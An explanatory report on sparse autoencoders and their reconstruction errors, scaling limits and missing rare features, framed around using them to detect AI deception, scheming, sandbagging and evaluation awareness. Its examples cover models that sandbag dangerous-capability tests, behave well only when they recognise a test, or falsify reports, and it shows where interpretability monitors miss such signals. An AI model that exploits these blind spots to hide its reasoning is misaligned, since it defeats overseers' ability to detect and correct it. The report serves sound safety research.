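# Errors in sparse autoencoders and what they mean for detecting deception in AI models

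## What a sparse autoencoder does and why safety researchers use it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network, usually a language model, as a short list of entries from a large dictionary. The SAE learns the dictionary from examples of those internal states, and researchers don't specify in advance which concepts it should contain. They inspect the entries afterward and find that many respond to something a person can name, such as legal terms or the apostrophe in "don't". The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how neural networks compute their outputs.

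Two groups applied the method to language models within weeks of each other in autumn 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, 2023) used it on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, used it to analyze a one-layer model. Safety was part of the motive from the start. Cunningham and colleagues were worried that AI systems might deceive people to reach undesirable goals, and Bricken and colleagues suggested using the method to monitor a network for one specific concept. Use of the method then grew quickly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025) trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on OpenAI's GPT-4, and by October 2026 Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues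 (*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, 2026) had surveyed 138 studies.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token, called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers pass information through one running vector per token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so the stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all previous layers (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

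A single number in the residual stream means little by itself, because rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions rather than coordinates. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, the concept's strength as the distance along that direction, and several concepts together as the sum of their vectors. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts are directions, from a strong version, in which all of them are, and cites work that found the strong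 version false in some models. This matters for SAEs because they can only write an activation as a sum of directions.

Concepts also don't each have their own neuron that an interpreter could read, and many neurons respond to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons or dimensions. This is possible because, although a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

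*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect in a network small enough to draw. The network had only two dimensions in which to store five concepts of differing importance. When all the concepts were active most of the time, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

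Concepts stored in the pentagon interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a concept active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each of its two neighbours, and at about −0.81 on the other two. The network can discard the negative readings by setting everything below zero to zero. The false readings of 0.31 remain unless the network filters them out too. If concepts rarely occur together, the benefit of storing more of them outweighs this interference.

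An SAE is trained to undo the packing. It takes a vector of a few thousand numbers and estimates which of perhaps a hundred thousand directions were added together to produce it. In general this has no unique answer, since many combinations add up to the same vector. Assuming that only a few directions are active at once makes the problem tractable.

This report distinguishes between features and latents. A feature is a concept that the model itself represents, whether or not any tool has found it. A latent is one entry in an SAE's dictionary. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both, which is only accurate if the SAE has succeeded. The definition of a feature is also not fully settled. Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three definitions and tentatively preferred a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to.

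### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation *x* and computes a strength for every latent. The decoder turns those strengths back into an approximate activation, x̂:

z = σ(Ex + a)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here *E* and *D* are matrices, *a* and *b* are constant vectors (biases), and σ is a rule that sets most of the strengths to zero. Each column of *D* is the direction of one latent, so the decoder's output is the bias plus the sum of these directions, each weighted by its entry in *z*. Bricken and colleagues tried dictionaries ranging from 512 latents, one for each neuron in the layer they studied, to 131,072.

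Training adjusts the matrices and biases over a very large sample of activations (8 billion in that study) to make a loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared error between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalises lists that use too much of the dictionary, and the number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The two terms conflict because, with a dictionary of fixed size, a shorter list generally means a worse reconstruction.

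In the 2023 versions, σ was the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and *S* was the L1 penalty, the sum of all the strengths. L1 is easy to train with, but it penalizes a latent for being strongly active even when it should be. For a single latent whose correct strength is 5, the loss is (5 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 5 − λ/2, so with λ = 1 the SAE gives the latent a strength of 4.5. Researchers call this systematic underestimate shrinkage. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) addresses it by splitting the encoder into one part that determines which latents are on and another that estimates how strongly, and applying the penalty only to the first.

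Two simpler rules are now common. TopK, which Gao and colleagues used, keeps the *k* largest strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero. No penalty term is then necessary, because *k* fixes the length of the list. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold θ:

JumpReLU(u) = u if u > θ, and 0 otherwise

JumpReLU's threshold removes weak readings, many of which are interference, and leaves strong ones unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) combined it with a penalty on the number of active latents rather than on their total strength. That number changes in jumps, so it has no slope that ordinary training can use. The team instead used readings close to each threshold to estimate how the average loss would change if that threshold moved slightly. On Google's Gemma 2 9B model, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK at equal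 sparsity.

Which rule is better at finding the model's features is a separate question, and a harder one, because nobody has the true list of features for a real model. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment on artificial data, where the true list is known. TopK recovered 98.4% of the 128 features at *k* = 20 but only 23.4% at *k* = 50. These percentages should not be applied to language models, but they suggest that recovery can depend heavily on *k*, which the experimenter has to guess.

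### A small example

In this example, an activation has three numbers, *x* = (4, 2, 1), and the SAE has four latents. For simplicity, the biases are zero and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, so each latent's raw reading is the dot product of its direction with *x*. The labels are invented.

| Latent | Direction | Raw reading | After ReLU | After TopK (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
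| 1, "French text" | (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2, "legal language" | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, "cookery" | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4, "computer code" | (−0.8, −0.6, 0) | −4.4 | 0 | 0 |

The cookery reading of 0.8 is interference. Nothing in the activation concerns food, but latent 3 points partly the same way as latent 1. Plain ReLU lets the reading through, and the reconstruction becomes (4.48, 1.36, 0), with a squared error of 1.64. TopK with *k* = 2 removes it, as would JumpReLU with a threshold of 1, and the decoder then returns

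4 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 0) = (4, 2, 0).

The list is now "French text, legal language", which is short and correct. Subtracting the reconstruction from the activation leaves (0, 0, 1). All four latents have a zero in the third position, so no combination of strengths could produce that 1. Suppose the model uses the third coordinate to record that the statement it is writing is false. The list omits this, and the squared error is only 1 out of a total squared length of 21.

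### How researchers score an SAE

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, which is 2 in the example. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the SAE's total squared error over a set of activations, divided by the total squared error from always guessing their average. An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the SAE does no better than guessing the average. If the average activation in the example were zero, the FVU would be 1/21, or just under 5%.

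A dictionary can score well on both L0 and FVU without being meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could give every activation its own latent and reconstruct it perfectly using only that latent. Its L0 and FVU would be ideal, but nobody could learn anything from the dictionary.

People need labels to read a dictionary. A label is a short description of what a latent responds to, usually written by another language model based on passages where the latent was active.

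The main alternative to an SAE is a much simpler tool, the linear probe. A probe is a single direction fitted to labeled examples of two classes, and its score for a new activation is the dot product of that activation with the direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) built a probe from only 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The probe's direction was the average difference between the two prompts' activations. An SAE probe is the same kind of classifier, but its input is one or a few latents instead of the raw activation.

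Researchers usually grade such detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The probes of Heidari and colleagues scored above 0.7 at the best layer of each of six models, but worse than chance at several other layers.

The literature on SAEs also covers two related tools, the transcoder and the crosscoder. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) defines a transcoder as a wider layer, with few active units, that imitates what one of the model's layers does to its input. A crosscoder uses a single dictionary to read or reconstruct the activations of several layers at once.

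### Why dishonest outputs make internals attractive

Safety researchers hope to detect several behaviours whose names overlap in meaning. Lying here means stating something the model believes to be false, while deception means trying to create a false belief in someone else. A model can deceive without lying, by choosing misleading truths, and it can state falsehoods without deceiving anyone, as when it writes fiction at a user's request. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adds that strategic deception is systematic and serves some further outcome. The paper also distinguishes it from reflexes that create false beliefs, such as an opossum playing dead. The dangerous cases in AI are more like a poker player's bluff, which the player makes because of what the opponent will think.

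*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) defines scheming as the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, which are goals the developers did not intend. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) drops the word "strategic" and defines it as covert misalignment. Sandbagging, the subject of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), means hiding capabilities during an evaluation. For instance, a model might deliberately fail a test of dangerous skills because a low score makes its release more likely. Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested. This is not dishonest in itself, but test results are worthless if the model behaves well only when it recognises a test.

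Most of these definitions refer to beliefs and goals, which a model's outputs do not show directly. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) defines deception by outputs alone, which makes it easier to measure but does not distinguish a mistake from a deliberate falsehood. Beliefs and goals are even harder to infer from the outputs of a capable scheming model, which could behave almost identically to an honest one under observation.

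One example is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. When asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But the rate at which the models raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone who monitored only their written reasoning would have concluded that evaluation awareness had declined.

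A model's internals may still be hard to read. Heidari and colleagues compared their probe scores with what the models wrote and found correlations below 0.19 in every model. In four of the six models, a random direction did as well as the probe or better, so the weak correlations may reflect a poor probe as much as models not writing down what they represent internally. Donnelly and colleagues used a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known property so that researchers can test detection methods on it. Theirs puts a section sign in its answer when it recognises an evaluation, but leaves that recognition out of its written reasoning. They tried to predict the sign from earlier activations using linear probes and two other families of methods, and none worked reliably. They did not test SAEs.

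Unlike a probe, an SAE trains on ordinary activations and needs no sorted examples. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have the clear examples of strategic deception needed to test a detector, and a probe also needs such examples for training. If the model has a feature for deceiving someone, an SAE's dictionary might contain a latent for it before anyone has observed the model deceiving. Anthropic researchers have reported deception-related latents in Claude 3 Sonnet.

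### What a safety user needs from a latent

Suppose a developer wants to use a latent labeled "deception" as an alarm. Training optimizes the autoencoder for accurate reconstruction and short lists of active latents. A working alarm also depends on three conditions that the training loss does not measure.

First, the dictionary must contain a latent for the concept. In the worked example it did not, so the record of a false statement ended up in the leftover, which has no labels.

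The latent must also fire when, and only when, the concept is active in the model. But interference made the cookery latent fire on a text without food, and a threshold high enough to prevent such false alarms may also stop a latent from firing when its concept is weakly present. Sometimes a more specialised latent carries the information instead. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against treating an inactive latent as proof that the information is absent.

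Finally, the label must be right. A latent that responds to stories about liars would look like a deception latent to anyone who saw only the passages that activate it most. But it would fire on a spy novel and might not fire when the model falsified a test report. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat every label as a hypothesis to be tested on new passages, including near misses. For a deception label, these would include a novel full of liars that the model summarises honestly, and a dry progress report in which the model makes a claim that it represents as false.

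## Reconstruction error, the part of an activation left unexplained

An SAE almost never reproduces an activation perfectly. The reconstruction error is whatever remains after subtracting the SAE's version from the original:

e = x − x̂

The activation therefore always equals x̂ + e, but the latents and their labels describe only x̂. In the earlier worked example, e was (0, 0, 1) and contained the model's record that a statement was false. A list of latents with nothing alarming on it is reassuring only to the extent that the error is small or carries little information, so researchers have tried to measure the error's size and content.

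### Two ways to size the error

One measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared length of the error divided by the squared length of the centred activation (the activation minus its average). At an FVU of 0.2, the SAE explains 80% of the variance, but the error is still √0.2, or about 0.45, times as long as the centred activation.

An error of that size could include a model's entire representation of deception. Suppose the model uses one direction to represent that it is deceiving someone, and this direction carries 1% of the variance. In a residual stream with 4,000 dimensions, the average direction carries 0.025%, so this one would carry 40 times the average. If the SAE missed it completely, the FVU would rise by only 0.01, for example from 0.19 to 0.20, which is too small a difference to suggest that anything important was missing.

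The other measure is the harm to the model's predictions. Researchers run the model, replace x with x̂ at one layer, run the remaining layers, and record how much the loss rises. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Many also report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens before and after the replacement. It can detect changes that don't affect the loss, such as a shift in probability among the incorrect tokens.

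How serious a rise in loss looks depends heavily on what it is compared with. Gao and colleagues inserted the reconstructions of their SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4. Compared with setting the activations to zero, the reconstructions recovered 98.2% of the loss. But zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor SAE scores well by this measure. The team preferred to measure the compute needed to train a model with the same loss from scratch, which was 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4.

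The two measures can also disagree. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the first token of a text has an activation more than ten times as long as the others at most layers. SAEs reconstruct it with a very low relative error, yet replacing it with its reconstruction raises the loss more than doing the same for other tokens. Conversely, Lee and Heimersheim note in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) that end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output, have larger reconstruction errors than ordinary SAEs but disturb the predictions less. Google DeepMind researchers have used a third measure, the accuracy that probes lose when they are applied to x̂ instead of x.

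These measures are all averages over ordinary text, so a feature that is active on one token in a million hardly affects them. A small error also doesn't prove that the latents are right. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance in artificial data while recovering almost none of its true features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that, for data along a single direction, infinitely many different SAEs have zero error.

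### Shrinkage

Part of the error comes from shrinkage, in which the L1 penalty lowers each latent's strength by λ/2. Signals weaker than λ/2 are lost entirely, because their latents don't fire. With λ = 1, for example, a latent that should have a strength of 0.4 has a strength of 0.

Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage by keeping the decoder and the set of active latents fixed, then solving for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. The corrected strengths were higher on average in ReLU SAEs. TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty, needed smaller corrections, some upward and some downward. Correcting the strengths closed only part of the quality gap between the two types, so the L1 penalty seems to cause other problems too.

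Newer SAEs still produce reconstructions that are somewhat too short. Engels, Smith and Tegmark found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that reconstructions from Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, are about 10% shorter than the activations. A reconstruction can be too short because it leaves something out, even if no latent is too weak. If the error accounts for 20% of the activation's squared length and lies at right angles to the reconstruction, the reconstruction has √0.8, or 0.89, of the activation's length. If a reconstruction pointed in exactly the right direction and was 10% too short, its squared error would be only 1% of the activation's squared length. Shrinkage is therefore a small part of the error in current SAEs.

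### The floor in the scaling laws

The obvious remedy is a larger dictionary. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4's activations and fitted a formula for the FVU of an SAE with *n* latents, of which *k* are active on each token:

FVU ≈ exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term falls as the dictionary grows. The second does not depend on *n*, so it sets a floor. The table gives the formula's values for *k* = 32, which are points on a fitted curve rather than measurements of particular SAEs.

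| Number of latents | Part that falls with size | Floor | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 16 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Making the dictionary 160 times larger removes less than a third of the error. Letting more latents fire lowers the floor slowly. It is still 0.16 at *k* = 512, and a list of 512 active concepts per token is hard to read. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew, which makes the most capable models harder to oversee with sparse autoencoders.

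Gao and colleagues did not expect a floor on the error, because a large enough dictionary can reconstruct anything. They included one because the formula fitted much better with it, and they say they don't fully understand it. They hypothesize that activations mix components with more and less structure, perhaps including some pure noise. To test how well SAEs reconstruct noise, they trained some on random 768-dimensional vectors. The error fell in proportion to n^−0.04, where n is the dictionary size, compared with about n^−0.26 for real GPT-2 activations of similar size. With those exponents, doubling the dictionary removes about 3% of the reducible error for noise and about 16% for real activations.

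The scaling curve alone can't show whether the error floor is noise or information that the model uses in a form SAEs can't learn. A safety team can ignore noise, but no dictionary of practical size will reveal such information.

### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues examined the error vector directly. They used SAEs for three models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and collected about 247,000 activations from 300 long passages. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these activations and tested the regressions on the rest.

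One regression predicted the squared length of the error from the activation, using a single direction **a**:

‖e‖² ≈ **a** · x

It explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in squared length, with the weakest results in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the identity of the token or the number of active latents, did much worse in most layers.

The other regression predicted the whole error vector, using a matrix *B*:

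e ≈ Bx

This explained between 15% and 72% of the variance, depending on the SAE. The share was lower for SAEs with more latents and for those with more active latents.

The toy SAE from the previous section shows why an error might be predictable in this way. With TopK, a matrix that keeps the third number of the activation and sets the others to zero predicts the error perfectly. With plain ReLU, the error was (−0.48, 0.64, 1), and its first two numbers come from the false alarm of the "cookery" latent, which fires only when 0.6x₁ is greater than 0.8x₂. Because this part of the error switches on and off, no matrix can reproduce it exactly.

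Engels and colleagues accordingly split the error in two. Linear error is Bx, the part that the regression predicts, and nonlinear error is the remainder, e − Bx. They suggest three sources for the total:

e = missing features + dense components + mistakes introduced by the SAE

Dense components are the parts of the activation that aren't a sparse sum of directions, such as noise. The hypothesis is that linear error consists mostly of missing features and dense components, while nonlinear error consists mostly of errors the SAE itself introduces.

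The main evidence for this comes from comparing SAEs of different widths. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, when L0 was fixed. The larger dictionaries must therefore have reduced the linear error, where missing features should be. If the trend continues, total error will level off above the nonlinear error, leaving some linear error that even a huge dictionary would not remove. In other layers, nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, though there were fewer SAEs to establish the trend.

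The same pattern appeared on individual tokens. The tokens that a small SAE reconstructed badly were mostly the same ones that a large SAE reconstructed badly. A developer therefore can't assume that a larger SAE will let a monitor interpret passages it couldn't interpret with a smaller one.

### Does the error contain concepts?

If linear error contains more missing features than nonlinear error, a new SAE should learn more from it. Engels and colleagues tested this by training one new SAE on each kind of error from an existing SAE, which had about 16,000 latents and came from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The two kinds of error were about equal in size. The SAE trained on linear error reached an FVU of about 0.54, compared with about 0.59 for the one trained on nonlinear error. The latents from linear error were also slightly easier to label. When a language model wrote a description of each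 latent and used it to predict where the latent would fire, it did about 5 percentage points better on those latents.

These differences go in the predicted direction, but they are small. Both new SAEs left more than half of their input unexplained, so neither part of the error looks like a set of concepts that a second dictionary could cleanly extract. The result also comes from a single SAE.

An experiment on partly artificial data gives firmer support to the proposed split. The researchers treated an SAE's reconstructions as real activations, passed them through the SAE again, deleted some latents to imitate missing features, and added known amounts of noise. Their estimate of the dense part correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the input, and their estimate of introduced mistakes correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the output. But the method failed when they built the data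 from random directions instead of real latents, so it depends on some unidentified property of the latents' geometry, which a model's missing features might not share.

Nonlinear error also hurts the model's performance. When the researchers added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of that part. Linear error perhaps reduced the loss slightly more than its size would suggest.

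A better encoder barely reduces nonlinear error. An encoder computes all the strengths in one step, which can lead it to choose the wrong latents. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search that builds up a good combination of latents for each activation, keeping the dictionary and the number of active latents fixed. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but nonlinear error hardly changed. SAEs from earlier parts of the model helped a little more, with outputs that predicted up to about 10% of the total error.

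These results suggest that the dictionaries are missing many concepts, since larger dictionaries learn things that smaller ones left in the linear error, but they don't identify any specific one. A regression that predicts half of the error also doesn't show that half of the error consists of missing concepts, because dense components can be linearly predictable too. Because all these figures are shares of variance, a rare feature for deception could be in either the linearly predictable part of the error or the rest without noticeably changing them.

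A more direct approach is to look for a known concept in the error. In *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues used statements in which a named speaker says that a city is or is not in some country. They trained linear probes on the full activation, the reconstruction and the error to recover facts about each statement, including whether it was true. Probes on the error were the most accurate at first, but their advantage over probes on the full activation seems to have come from poor tuning. In further tests on other data sets, a better method of fitting the probes made them all more accurate and put those on the full activation ahead. The reconstruction also held plenty of information about truth, but a probe could still recover whether a statement was true from the error alone, so the SAE does not fully capture this concept, which is relevant to lying.

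### Are the errors worse than random ones?

A large error would matter little if it lay in directions that barely affect the model's output. In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 small by replacing an activation with its reconstruction and, separately, with a random point at the same distance from the original. The reconstruction changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, depending on the layer. The two replacements should have had about the same effect if SAE errors were like random noise. Shrinkage did not explain the difference, since shortening the original activation to match the reconstruction's length had almost no effect.

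SAEs may systematically lose information that is especially important to the model. Alternatively, the random points may have been an unfair comparison, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose a model has 1,000 dimensions but its activations occupy only 500 of them. A random step puts half its squared length into the unused dimensions, so the part that affects the model is only 0.71 times as long as the whole step. An SAE error would probably stay within the 500 used dimensions and have its full effect.

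A fairer test needs random steps that resemble the variation in real activations. In a separate study of GPT-2, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) had already tried to construct such steps by moving from a real activation *x* toward an artificial one, drawn from a distribution with the same average and correlations as real activations. Lee and Heimersheim later noticed that the direction from *x* to a target *t* is t − x, so every such step also removes part of *x*, and that removal has a large effect of its own. They instead used the difference between two artificial activations, or between two real ones, neither of which was *x*. Heimersheim has since added a note to the earlier report to say that he is less confident in its results.

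With the new baseline, most of Gurnee's gap went away. Lee and Heimersheim first confirmed Gurnee's original result that reconstructions disturb GPT-2 far more than steps in completely random directions. Steps in their new directions disturbed it about as much as the reconstructions, and at layer 6 the match was close for SAEs with a range of L0 values. Engels and colleagues say the effect disappeared. Lee and Heimersheim are more cautious, because the match varied considerably between layers and they relied mainly on averages.

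The correction removes the evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful, but the errors still do damage. The new baseline moves an activation along the difference between two other activations, typically from unrelated passages. Such a move changes what the model predicts, and an SAE error of the same length does about as much damage. The errors therefore lie largely in directions that the model uses, so they are unlikely to be mostly noise that it ignores.

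### Error nodes in circuit tracing

Reconstruction errors become visible in circuit tracing, where researchers draw a graph of how latents influence one another, from the words of the prompt to the model's output. If they built the graph from reconstructions alone, mistakes at each layer would feed into the next, and the graph would describe a different and worse model. So they keep the error as an extra term. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) writes the residual stream after each layer as x = decode(a) + e, where *a* is the list of latent strengths and *e* is the error. This leaves the model's output unchanged, but each *e* enters the graph as an error node that influences other nodes and that nobody can interpret.

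Kutsyk and colleagues studied what these error nodes do when Gemma 2 2B chooses a verb to follow a phrase such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb must agree with "girls" and not with "assistants". They scored performance on a scale where 1 is the full model and 0 is a model with every node in the graph replaced by its average value. They then replaced the residual stream's error nodes at the last word with their averages in all but the final two layers. This reduced the score to 0.13, although all the latents could still respond.

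They then reset some latents to their undamaged values. Resetting about 25 latents in each of layers 18 and 19 brought the score back to roughly 0.8. The error nodes therefore seem to matter largely because later latents depend on them. The authors favour the explanation that the model computes some features gradually over several layers, and that an SAE trained on one layer misses the half-finished versions. They also consider a simpler explanation, that the errors contain ordinary features the SAEs never learned. A third possibility is that removing the errors gives later layers an unnatural input that they handle badly. The experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right, and the authors call their results preliminary. But it does show that a monitor reading only the earlier layers' latents would have missed information the model needed for a simple point of grammar.

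The most detailed figures on how much of a computation passes through error nodes come from Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). The paper used transcoders, which imitate what a layer does rather than reconstructing its activation. In its cross-layer version, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model had 10 million latents and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million latents and an error of 21.7%.

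Errors of this size add up across layers. When the researchers ran the small model with transcoder outputs and no error nodes, its most likely next token matched the original model's on only 50% of a varied set of prompts. They chose prompts that the model got right without being very confident, so the rate on easy text is probably higher.

With the error nodes included, the graph reproduces the model's output exactly, and the researchers can calculate how much of it they have explained. They use two scores:

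- The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that they can trace all the way back to the words of the prompt through latents. The rest starts at an error node.
- The completeness score gives partial credit. It measures how much of the input to each important node comes from something other than an error.

For one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 on replacement and 0.80 on completeness. About 39% of the influence on the output therefore began at error nodes. Separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78 on the same prompt. Their replacement score is much lower because they need longer chains of latents to describe the same computation, and each step can add error.

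A full graph can have millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the less influential nodes to make it readable. They count what they removed as unexplained, so the graphs people read explain less than the full ones. For a prompt that asked the model to complete an acronym, the completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the 55 nodes left by their default setting, and 0.58 with 27 nodes.

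Even a high score doesn't prove that the graph shows the model's real mechanism. Adding the errors back guarantees that the output matches the model's on that one prompt, but the researchers calculate the errors for that prompt and then hold them fixed. In the real model, changing a latent would change the errors too. When the researchers compared the effects of such changes in the graph and in the model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

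Error nodes can also prevent researchers from tracing a behavior to its cause. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to write a macro that searches for passwords, in a request disguised with misspellings and erratic capitals, and it refused. Latents related to refusal were active at the start of its reply, but the researchers could not trace what had activated them because nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the prompt was very unlike typical text, on which a transcoder should do better. However, people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual text on purpose.

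## Concepts the dictionary never learns

Part of the reconstruction error comes from missing features, which are features of the model that have no latent in the SAE. But a feature can also be missing without causing any error. In the earlier toy SAE, suppose the model represents "Quebec contract" as the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0). At a strength of 5, this gives the activation (4, 3, 0), which the SAE reconstructs perfectly as 4 × "French text" plus 3 × "legal language". The dictionary has no latent for "Quebec contract", so an alarm that relied on one would never go off. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar hypothetical example, in which latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

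A dead latent, a dictionary entry that never fires, is a different problem. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and counted a latent as dead if it did not fire on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the latents in the smallest SAE were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working latents. A dictionary can therefore have millions of unused entries and still lack latents for many features. The count also depends on the sample. A latent for something that occurs once in 100 million tokens would have about a 90% chance of being counted as dead in this test, even if it worked perfectly.

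### Why training favors frequent concepts

A latent reduces the squared error only on tokens where it fires. Suppose a feature is active on a fraction *p* of tokens, always at strength *s*, and no other latent can represent it. Without its own latent, the feature adds *s*² to the squared error each time it occurs. A latent for it therefore reduces the average squared error by

p × s²

An L1 penalty reduces the benefit slightly, to p(s − λ/2)², because each firing adds to the loss and shrinkage leaves some of the error in place. The table compares two invented concepts, ignoring the penalty.

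| Concept | Active tokens per million | Strength | Squared error removed per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and weak | 10,000 | 2 | 40,000 |
| Rare and strong | 1 | 20 | 400 |

The rare concept is ten times as strong, but a latent for the common one removes 100 times as much error. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, training favors the common concept, regardless of how dangerous either one is. The rare one would need a strength of 200 to remove as much error.

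Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) derive a general version of this result in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They assume that every feature is a single direction of equal strength, at right angles to the others, and that each latent represents only one feature. Under these assumptions, the best dictionary of *N* latents has one for each of the *N* most frequent features and none for the rest. Features in real models overlap, so the rule is only approximate there.

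Rare features are also slower to learn. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average training update to a latent's direction is proportional to how often its feature is active. Under plain gradient descent, a feature active on one token in a million would take 10,000 times as long to learn as one active on one token in a hundred. Adam, a training method used for many SAEs, narrows this gap but doesn't close it. Training may therefore end before an SAE learns a rare concept, even if the SAE has room for it.

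The same bias appears in SAEs for image models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports finding no latent that matched birds with purple underparts, which appear in very few of the training photographs. None of the four images retrieved for the concept showed such a bird.

### Coverage in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues measured how closely a dictionary's coverage of concepts follows how often those concepts appear in text. They picked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), choosing concepts they could count by searching for a single word. To check whether a concept had a latent, they gave the model a prompt that mentioned it, took the five most active latents on the last token, and had Claude describe each one. A person then judged whether any of the descriptions was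 specific to the concept.

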